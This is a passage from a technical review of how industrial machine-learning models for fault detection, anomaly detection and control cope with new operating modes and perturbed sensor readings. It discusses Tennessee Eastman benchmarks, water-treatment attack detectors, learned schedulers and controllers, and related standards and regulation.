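Classifiers trained without data from the new mode did well between modes 3 and 6 and among modes 1, 4 and 5, but much worse when mode 2 was the new one. Mode 2 was also the most statistically different from the other modes, and especially from mode 5, although both make G and H in the same ratio. An engineer therefore could not have predicted from the product ratio alone how hard the change would be. Between modes 1 and 2, the correlations among the sensors changed drastically for some faults, including a sticking valve and disturbances in the condenser.

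Training on all five other modes generally improved accuracy over training on one, but it helped little when one of the five closely resembled the new mode. The variety of the training data therefore mattered more than the amount, as in the oscillator experiments of Norton and colleagues.

Adaptation usually helped, and the optimal-transport methods did best. But adapting between some similar modes reduced performance, for example when a classifier trained on mode 3 was applied to mode 5. With data from all five old modes, every adaptation method beat the classifiers trained on a single mode without adaptation.

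Two features of the benchmark make these results look better than they would be in a real plant. It has nearly equal numbers of samples for each state, as optimal transport requires. Montesuma and colleagues also rescaled every variable by its mean and standard deviation within each mode, including the supposedly new one. In the pressure example, this changes both averages, 100 and 110, to zero, which removes the cause of the false alarms. Even the source-only classifier therefore used data from the new mode, so the benchmark does not truly test domain generalisation.

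Later work on the same process does not fill the gap. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) makes 80% of the new mode's samples available before the test. Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport*, list cross-domain fault detection among their keywords but report results only within each mode, where their detector and one based on diffusion models did best.

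The method treats each sample as a pile of sand that has to move just beyond its nearest neighbours with the least total effort. Sand from samples in crowded regions can stay close by, while sand from isolated samples has to move far, which gives those samples a high anomaly score. A few healthy samples from a new mode would therefore score as high as a fault. After hundreds of such samples, their nearest neighbours would be one another and their scores would fall, but so would the scores of samples from a fault that had lasted as long.

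### Faults learned in another mode

Plants rarely record every fault in every mode. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Fault Diagnosis across Heterogeneous Domains via Self-Adaptive Temporal-Spatial Attention and Sample Generation*, tested detectors trained on each fault in only one of two modes. In each Tennessee Eastman task, the training data contained healthy operation from both modes, seven faults from one and eight different faults from the other. The test covered all 15 faults in both modes, so it included new combinations of fault and mode, even though every fault and both modes had appeared in training. Bansal and colleagues similarly withheld combinations of control settings.

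The table gives the percentage of samples that each model classified correctly. The first two models come from research on single operating modes. The next three were designed for several modes, but on the assumption that every fault appears in each mode. The last is the paper's own model.

| Model | Modes 1 and 4 | Modes 2 and 5 | Modes 3 and 6 | Modes 1 and 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
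| CNN-LSTM | 14.6 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 27.4 | 35.8 |
| MCNN-DBiGRU | 15.8 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| MSG-ACN | 41.7 | 83.8 | 70.2 | 78.8 | 68.6 |
| MGAMN | 28.2 | 67.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| SDAGN | 26.7 | 63.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 43.0 |
| TSA-SAN | 95.2 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |

The models could recognise only some faults outside the mode in which they had learned them. With modes 2 and 5, the CNN-LSTM recognised 97% of the samples with a pressure loss in one feed line, but only 9% of those with a fault in the condenser's cooling water. Several models had a recognition rate of 0.0909, or one eleventh, for some faults. If one eleventh of each fault's test samples came from the mode in which the model had learned it, a model that always recognised the fault in that mode and never in the other would get this score.

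These failures were often missed faults rather than false alarms. With modes 1 and 4, the best rival model labelled many samples of six faults as healthy. With modes 2 and 5, all six models correctly labelled at least 97% of the healthy samples. However, they had trained on healthy data from both modes, so the experiment does not show how they would label healthy samples from a third mode.

The team's own model uses the healthy data to translate faults from one mode to the other. It assumes that a fault moves each reading by the same number of standard deviations in both:

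$$\tilde x_2=\mu_2+\sigma_2\,\frac{x_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of healthy readings in each mode. If a healthy temperature is 40 ± 2 degrees in the first mode and 60 ± 1 in the second, a faulty reading of 50 in the first becomes 65 in the second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may fail because it is based only on healthy data. They also train on mixtures of healthy and faulty samples to represent faults that develop slowly.

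An average of 96.9% suggests that the assumption works well in this simulation, although the methods it was compared with were not designed for the task. The method still has to be adapted to the new mode, but this is practical because it needs only healthy data, which operators can collect by running the plant in that mode.

The two Tennessee Eastman studies differ on which pairs of modes are hardest. Montesuma and colleagues found modes 1 and 4 similar and modes 2 and 5 far apart. In the table, all six models did worst on modes 1 and 4 and best on modes 2 and 5.

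Scaling is one possible reason for the disagreement. The 2023 benchmark removed each mode's average level from the data before passing it to the classifiers, while the rival networks in the 2025 study may have received data that still included it. The 2025 study also used different faults, and windows of about three hours instead of 30 hours. The difference between two modes therefore seems to depend on how engineers prepare the data as well as on the plant.

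A second experiment, on a simulated stirred reactor, shows the effect of distance between modes more clearly. Li and colleagues used the same division of faults for three pairs of modes that differed only in temperature set point. All six models were least accurate on the pair whose set points were 10 degrees apart. The CNN-LSTM, for example, scored 76% on that pair, and 87% and 92% on the two pairs that were 5 degrees apart.

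### Unknown faults and unknown modes

Plants also develop faults that nobody has recorded. In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, the same team (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) trained detectors on two modes and tested them in those modes with one unknown fault added. On the Tennessee Eastman process, six existing methods wrongly rejected only 1% to 2% of the known states, but each accepted, on average, more than half of the unknown faults as known states. The corresponding error rates for the team's method were 1.12% and 1.28%.

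The existing methods struggled partly because each state forms two clusters of data, one per mode. Suppose normal readings lie near 0 in one mode and near 10 in the other. A detector with a single centre at 5 has to accept everything within about 5 units, including an unknown fault at 5. The team's method gives each cluster its own centre, so it can reject the fault by accepting only readings within, say, 1 unit of either centre.

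In this example, the tighter boundary would also reject a healthy third mode at 5, which the looser one would have accepted. A detector that catches more unknown faults can therefore also raise more false alarms in unknown modes, at least if it uses only the readings. Li and colleagues did not test a third mode, so the size of this effect is unknown.

They also tested their method on a real laboratory rig with two modes and two faults. It reached 99.7% accuracy, but one existing method reached 99.5%, so the large advantage seen in simulation did not appear on the rig.

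### Tampered readings

Tests of attack detectors usually alter the sensor readings while keeping the plant's operation the same. In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on recordings from SWaT, a real water-treatment testbed, and BATADAL, a simulated water network. They chose perturbations to cause as many errors as possible while keeping each sensor within its valid range, which is a much harsher test than random noise.

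Nine of the 14 detectors fell below 5% accuracy. The table shows eight of the 14. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy: clean → perturbed | Recall: clean → perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 99.7% → 0% | 99.1% → 0% |
| Random forest | SWaT | 98.5% → 0% | 97.8% → 0% |
| Feedforward network with smoothing | SWaT | 97.8% → 67.4% | 85.4% → 98.5% |
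| Support vector machine | SWaT | 96.0% → 12.1% | 85.1% → 100% |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 84.4% → 50.2% | 85.0% → 0% |
| Naive Bayes, trained on perturbed data | SWaT | 84.4% → 0% | 85.0% → 0% |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 68.3% → 0.2% | 50.8% → 0% |
| Decision tree, trained on perturbed data | BATADAL | 67.1% → 26.3% | 59.2% → 37.1% |

The convolutional network was the most accurate of the 14 detectors on unperturbed data but misclassified every perturbed sample. Training on perturbed data helped the decision tree but not the naive Bayes detector.

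The support vector machine flagged every attack, but its accuracy and precision both equal the share of attacks in the data, about 12%, as they would if it labelled every sample an attack. Ghosh and colleagues still credit it with some robustness. The feedforward network did better, perhaps because it smooths its inputs, but its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it raised an alarm on about 37% of the normal samples.

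Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that always outputs "normal" would score about 88% on SWaT with or without perturbations, which is better than every detector in the study under attack. The scoring also counts an alarm on tampered normal data as an error. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid wasting operators' time, but an operator might want the alarm because someone has falsified the readings.

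*Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026) describes a more graded test that sorts perturbations into four tiers: readings within the plant's observed variation, readings beyond it that still obey the physics, readings close to the physical limits, and readings that break them. The last tier checks that the detectors work at all. Ten constraints, such as an energy balance and limits on how fast each sensor can change, determine what is physically possible.

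The plan covers eight detectors and 134 days of records from a real facility. Blakely expects the main types of detector to miss changes that look acceptable individually but are significant together. The April presentation describes work in progress and reports no detection results.

The second tier matters most for new modes because readings that go beyond the plant's history but obey its physics could come from either careful tampering or a healthy plant running a new recipe. A detector that flags all such readings would score very well on Blakely's test but raise constant false alarms after a change of mode. The test would not reveal this problem because its normal samples come from steady operation during the same 134 days that supply the training data.

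### Scoring one detector on both tests

None of these studies tests the same detectors on both perturbed sensor readings and an unseen operating mode. The Tennessee Eastman studies change the mode or the faults but do not corrupt the sensor readings. Ghosh and colleagues corrupt the readings but take their normal data from the same recordings, so they do not measure how many false alarms a change in production would cause.

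Smoothing removes brief disturbances but not a lasting change such as a new operating mode. The feedforward network's relative success is therefore little reason to expect it to treat a new mode as normal.

Normalisation could improve both perturbation robustness and regime generalisation while making a detector worse at finding faults. The network in the 2023 benchmark uses instance normalisation, which rescales each internal signal by its own mean and standard deviation within the window. This largely cancels a constant shift in a sensor's readings, whether the shift comes from a new mode or from a false offset on the gauge. But it also cancels a real fault that appears only as a constant shift. Li and colleagues note that such normalisation can discard useful information, and their version allows the network to restore some of it.

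A fair comparison would therefore also have to measure missed faults, which the Tennessee Eastman simulations would allow. Researchers could train each detector on five modes, using no data from the sixth, not even its averages. They could then measure its errors on noisy readings from the five training modes, its false alarms on healthy runs in the sixth, and the faults it misses there.

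## What industrial studies, reviews and standards report

A learned controller chooses commands for a plant instead of forecasting or labelling its readings. Two recent studies report that their controllers generalise to unfamiliar conditions. Most of those conditions were noise, delays, breakdowns and weakened actuators, and only one study tested anything close to a new operating regime.

### A robot scheduler with delays and breakdowns

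In *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a simulated line where robots assemble gear reducers. The controller learned by trial and error to assign jobs to robots and set how each arm moves, so that the work finishes early and uses little energy.

The model was trained without disturbances and then tested with two kinds. In one test, the time for each operation varied at random, with a standard deviation of 10%, 30% or 50% of its typical duration. In the other, robots broke down with a probability of 1%, 3% or 5%, and each repair took 1.5 to 3 times as long as the interrupted task.

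For comparison, the team trained separate controllers at each level of disturbance. This is a good baseline because delays and breakdowns would slow down even a perfect scheduler, so only the gap between the two kinds of controller shows how much performance is lost to unfamiliar conditions.

Wan and colleagues report an average "coverage" of 92.78% and a mean performance loss below 7.5%, which they describe as strong OOD generalisation. Coverage is the share of the specially trained controllers' range of results that falls within the ordinary controller's range. It is a weak measure because scattered results span a wider range. If the specially trained controllers finish a batch in 100 to 110 minutes and the ordinary one takes anywhere from 90 to 150, the ordinary controller's coverage is 100%, although it is often far slower.

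The average loss is more informative, but its units are unclear. The 7.5% seems to come from a gap of 0.075 between two averages. The study rescales time and energy to unit variance before combining them. If the gap is on that scale, it is a fraction of a standard deviation rather than a percentage of time or energy.

The product, the five assembly operations and the goals stayed the same throughout. Delays and breakdowns are everyday variation within one way of running the line, so the results are closer to perturbation robustness than to regime generalisation. However, neither test is a perturbation under the strict definition, because the controller's information is correct and the best schedule changes. A new regime might be a different product, or the same product with its operations in another order.

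Some of the robustness probably comes from rules that engineers wrote by hand. Before each decision, the method works out which actions the constraints allow and converts the network's proposed action into an allowed one. If a robot is out of service, these rules can exclude it whatever the network has learned. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes fixed constraints, so someone would have to rewrite the rules for a regime with different constraints.

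The paper also uses "generalise" to mean applying the same training method to other problems, in this case traffic signals and electric vehicle charging stations. Success there shows that engineers can reuse the method, but not that a trained scheduler can handle a new operating regime.

### One controller for 25 systems

Agyei and Sarhadi (2026), in *Generalist AI Control*, trained one network to control 25 systems, including water tanks, a chemical reactor and an aircraft. The network learned by copying conventional controllers, each designed for one system. These compute the command *u* from the system's state *x* and the accumulated gap between the target *r* and the output *y*:

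$$u=-Kx+k_i\int (r-y)\,dt$$

Engineers call this design linear quadratic integral (LQI) control. In each of the roughly 315,000 training examples, the target jumped to a new value and stayed there.

"Generalist" here refers to the number of systems the network was trained on. The network needs a tag that identifies the system, and Agyei and Sarhadi state that it cannot generalise to systems outside its training set. They claim only that it generalises to unfamiliar conditions in the systems it was trained on.

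One group of tests limited the actuators. Under the tightest limit on command size, the LQI controller for two masses joined by a spring became unstable, while the network still followed the target. Under a limit on how fast the command could change, the LQI controller for the chemical reactor oscillated widely, but the network did not.

The LQI controller had trouble because of windup. While an actuator is at its limit, the controller's accumulated error keeps growing, so the controller keeps driving the actuator long after it should have stopped. The LQI controller apparently lacked the standard corrections for this. The network receives only the last eight time steps, so it may have no long-running total to wind up. If so, its advantage comes from its design and not from having learned to handle a weak actuator.

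With noisy readings and outside disturbances, the network followed the target more closely than LQI on the reactor. On the two masses, it followed the target slightly less closely than LQI but moved the actuator much less.

The tests with new targets come closest to testing a new regime. Agyei and Sarhadi made the target follow a sine wave and started the systems from states not seen in training, and the network tracked the target successfully. The eight target values it received in training were nearly always identical, so a moving target was new to it. But the LQI formula is the same for a target of any shape, so a network that has copied it accurately should follow a sine wave as long as the system's state stays within the range seen in training.

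The table sorts the tests from both studies.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler: variable durations | Time per operation | Product, operations, goals | Close to perturbation robustness |
| Scheduler: breakdowns | Number of working robots | Product, operations, goals | Close to perturbation robustness |
| 25-system controller: noisy readings | Measurements | System and actuator | Perturbation robustness |
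| 25-system controller: actuator limits | Size or speed of commands | System and kind of target | Neither exactly, since the equipment changed |
| 25-system controller: sine-wave targets | Target and starting state | System and actuator | Regime generalisation |

### What feedback can and cannot correct

Results for controllers are hard to compare with results for forecasters, because a controller can correct its errors. Suppose a leak lowers the level in a tank by 0.1 cm per step, and the model leaves it out. A forecast for 50 steps ahead will be 5 cm too high. A controller with the same model measures the level at every step, so the level stays only about 0.1 cm below its target.

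Feedback can also correct a model that misjudges how strongly a command affects the plant. Suppose each unit of command raises the level by *a* cm, but the model puts the effect at *b* cm. If the gap between target and level is *e*, a controller that tries to close it in one step commands *e*/*b*. The remaining gap is

$$e_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{a}{b}\right)e_t$$

If a new regime raises the flow by half, *a*/*b* is 1.5, and a gap of 2 cm becomes −1 cm, then 0.5 cm, and soon disappears. A forecaster with the same model would underestimate every rise by a third.

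If the flow is 2.5 times as high as the model expects, the gap goes from 2 cm to −3 cm, then 4.5 cm, then −6.75 cm. Each correction takes the level further from the target. The level may soon reach values absent from the training data, where the model could be even less accurate.

Engineers can reduce this risk by correcting only part of the gap at each step. With corrections of one-fifth, the same gap halves every time. But smaller corrections still widen the gap if the model has the direction of an effect wrong. In the earlier pump and valve example, training with noise gave the valve a weight of about +0.5, although its true effect was −1. A controller using the valve alone to raise the level would create the combination that the records lack. It would open the valve, the level would fall, and it would open the valve further. The gap would triple at each step with full corrections and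 grow by 40% with corrections of one-fifth, until the valve was fully open.

Feedback cannot correct a faulty gauge. If the gauge reads 10 cm too low, the controller holds the tank 10 cm too high.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The controller often still worked after they changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Like the actuator limits, these changes affect the equipment rather than how it is run, but they produce unfamiliar states. The controller passed if it kept the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps.

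Averaged over 100 runs per setting, the controller handled different masses well but did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. At many settings it stayed safe even though its states were very unlike the training data. An inaccurate controller could still pass, because any position within the limits counts and the test lasts only 20 steps.

Lin and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar data alone is a poor reason to raise an alarm. They instead predict whether the system is about to leave its safe range, and put an uncertainty band around the prediction. The method, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the band after each result:

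$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here α is the miss rate the engineer will accept, *m_t* is 1 if the true value fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the band adapts. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next band.

The share of misses approaches α in the long run, whatever regime the plant is in, but the guarantee is much weaker over short periods. If α and its starting value are 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the share of misses after *T* steps can differ from 10% by up to 19/*T*. That allows up to 29 misses in the first 100 steps, or five hours in a plant with a reading every three minutes. The misses could all come just after a change of regime, when operators most need the warning.

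### Two reviews

The reviews report the same shortage of regime tests across more studies. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* covers models that combine data with known physics to find faults and predict how long equipment will last. The reviewers searched two databases for publications since 2012 and a preprint server for papers since 2023, with a final search in May 2025. The searches returned 8,460 records, or 4,982 after preprocessing. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and two reviewers screened 1,528. A filter for journal and conference quality left 212. The paper gives this as the number of studies reviewed, but the reviewers excluded 83 after reading the full texts, so its findings rest on 129. About half concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings.

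Most of the evidence for generalisation in industrial studies concerns familiar conditions, and simulated training data can hide this. Suppose an engineer has records of a motor at low speeds and adds simulated records at high speeds. If a model trained on both does well at high speed, it has not generalised to a new regime, because high speed was in its training data. Comparing it with a model trained only on the real records partly measures the benefit of the extra data.

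The review found a similar problem in a study by Abiria and colleagues (2025). They fitted the constants of two physical laws to their whole dataset before setting aside the test data, so the test conditions had already influenced the model.

"Robustness" has no settled meaning in these studies either. Some authors use it to mean tolerance of noisy sensors, others steady accuracy across battery types. Jin and colleagues (2024) use it to mean avoiding false alarms, which they tested on one turbine with one documented fault. The reviewers concluded that such results are too varied to combine.

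In one of the reviewed studies, S. K. Singh and colleagues (2024) combined a physical simulation of a diesel engine with neural networks to identify faults. On test-bed data, their model tolerated sensor noise better than a purely data-driven network and also performed better at engine speeds absent from the training data. The simulation can calculate how a healthy engine behaves at a new speed, whereas a network alone would have to extrapolate. The review gives no figures for either improvement, but the result is further evidence that robustness and generalisation need not come at each other's expense.

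*Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (Lee, Stone and colleagues, 2025) reviews a newer type of model predictive control that uses generative models. A model predictive controller uses a model to predict the results of possible command sequences and picks the sequence that best meets the control objective. It carries out only the first command, then measures the plant again and repeats the process. Generative models can supply many plausible futures instead of a single forecast.

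Lee and colleagues review five families of generative models, from adversarial networks to large language models. The 29 studies in their tables come mostly from robotics and autonomous driving, with only a few from manufacturing. They found that most studies tested their methods under conditions like those in training. According to the review, researchers have not systematically tested common changes such as drifting parameters, varying materials and differences between machines. A planned change of operating regime would be a further test.

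They also warn that some generative models need many calculation steps per forecast, while a manufacturing controller may need a new command within milliseconds. Feedback protects less when the model is slow, because an error has longer to grow before the next correction.

### A form for documenting robustness

Better documentation would at least show which tests a developer has run. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for models that work on industrial time series. The form records the model's version and intended use, the data, the test results and the known limitations.

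The developer could record a new operating regime in several places on the card. The developer has to define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, including the plant's operating modes, under which the model should perform well. Gaps between this domain and the training data should guide the choice of tests. Under the protocol, these tests should preferably use real records from particular batches, machines or operating regimes, but can use simulated sensor faults or noise where real data are scarce. For each test, the developer reports the same error and uncertainty measures as for ordinary data. The limitations field can list regimes where the model is not expected to work.

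So the card can cover regime generalisation, but it does not guarantee that developers test it. Developers choose the test cases, and one with records from only one regime could test only for noise and dead sensors. A reader would have to check which test cases a good robustness score is based on.

One option in the protocol is to define the domain by setting an acceptable range for each sensor. In the pump and valve example, the pump can normally be on or off and the valve open or shut, so separate ranges would accept a running pump with a shut valve, even though that combination never occurred in training. To detect it, the developer would have to describe the signals jointly.

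The paper's worked example is a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation, so it does not show how the card performs in a working plant. Windmann and colleagues report that organising the data and test cases took most of the effort, and that software could then produce the card fairly easily.

### What law and standards mean by robustness

The card also maps its fields to the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. Many plant models may fall outside that category, but Windmann and colleagues think it would very likely include models that inform dosing or the release of pharmaceutical batches.

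The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment" (quoted from the unofficial copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu). This wording clearly covers a dead sensor, but it fits a new operating regime less easily, because a plant that runs a new recipe on purpose has no error or fault. A lawyer might argue that the change creates an inconsistency between the plant and the training data, but the text does not settle this.

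The accuracy requirement may be more relevant. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page refers to an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's lifecycle. If the intended use includes several recipes, a model that becomes inaccurate when the recipe changes could fall short of this requirement, even if it handles sensor faults well. Article 15 does not specify measurement methods, but it calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and requires developers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

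ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is more technical. According to Windmann and colleagues, its first part gives an overview of methods, while the second emphasises formal verification and worst-case guarantees, which they consider hard to apply to typical industrial models. A common guarantee of this type is that for every input change δ no larger than ε,

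$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\tau$$

where τ is the largest acceptable change in the output. A proof of this covers every small error in the readings, including ones that no experimenter has tried. But it only shows that the output stays steady, which even a constant model achieves, and not that the output is correct in a new regime. Formal methods can also prove other properties, for example that a predicted level never exceeds the height of the tank. That could hold in every regime, but a forecast can stay inside the tank and still be badly wrong.

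### Evidence from working plants

Wan and colleagues also tried their scheduler, trained on past factory records, in a factory that makes parts for elevator doors. It completed an order of five workpieces in 132.1 seconds, compared with 178.7 for the factory's existing rule-based scheduler, and used 42.7% less energy. Equipment and staffing were the same for both, so the pilot tested ordinary conditions rather than a new regime. The factory could still fall back on its rule-based scheduler, but the reported trial did not test switching back to it.

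The team suggests that guaranteed compliance with the constraints removes the need for safety cages or hardware interlocks while engineers refine a robot's controller. This claim is too strong, because the guarantee covers only the constraints that someone has written down. It also assumes that the controller has correct information about the robots, so a faulty sensor could make a forbidden action look allowed.

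Agyei and Sarhadi flew a small quadcopter with their controller, without retraining it. The quadcopter held its altitude much as it had in simulation, despite sensor noise, delays and air movements that the simulation lacked. This is useful evidence of robustness on real hardware, but the quadcopter was one of the 25 systems in the training set, and the task was also familiar.

There is little published field evidence for models of equipment health. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* found no operational deployment among the studies it reviewed. It places the methods at about level 3 or 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning a proof of concept or a laboratory test. None of the studies examined how to maintain a model after deployment, when operating conditions drift or new faults appear. Few reported calibrated uncertainty estimates,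 which an operator could use to decide when to stop relying on a forecast.

Some studies used data from real equipment. Ramirez and colleagues (2024) checked predicted transformer temperatures against fibre-optic sensors at a floating solar plant. This is a stronger test than a simulation, but it does not show how operators would respond if the model failed in a new regime. The review stops at May 2025 and excludes transport, so relevant deployments may exist in other fields, in later work or in unpublished company records.

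In one of the reviewed methods, B. Sun and colleagues (2023) run a physical simulation of a battery alongside a neural network, and retrain the network when its predictions differ too much from the simulation's. A plant could use the same comparison as a fallback mechanism, to decide when to stop using a learned model. The comparison works only if the simulation remains accurate in the new regime. If both models are wrong in the same way, it won't detect the error.
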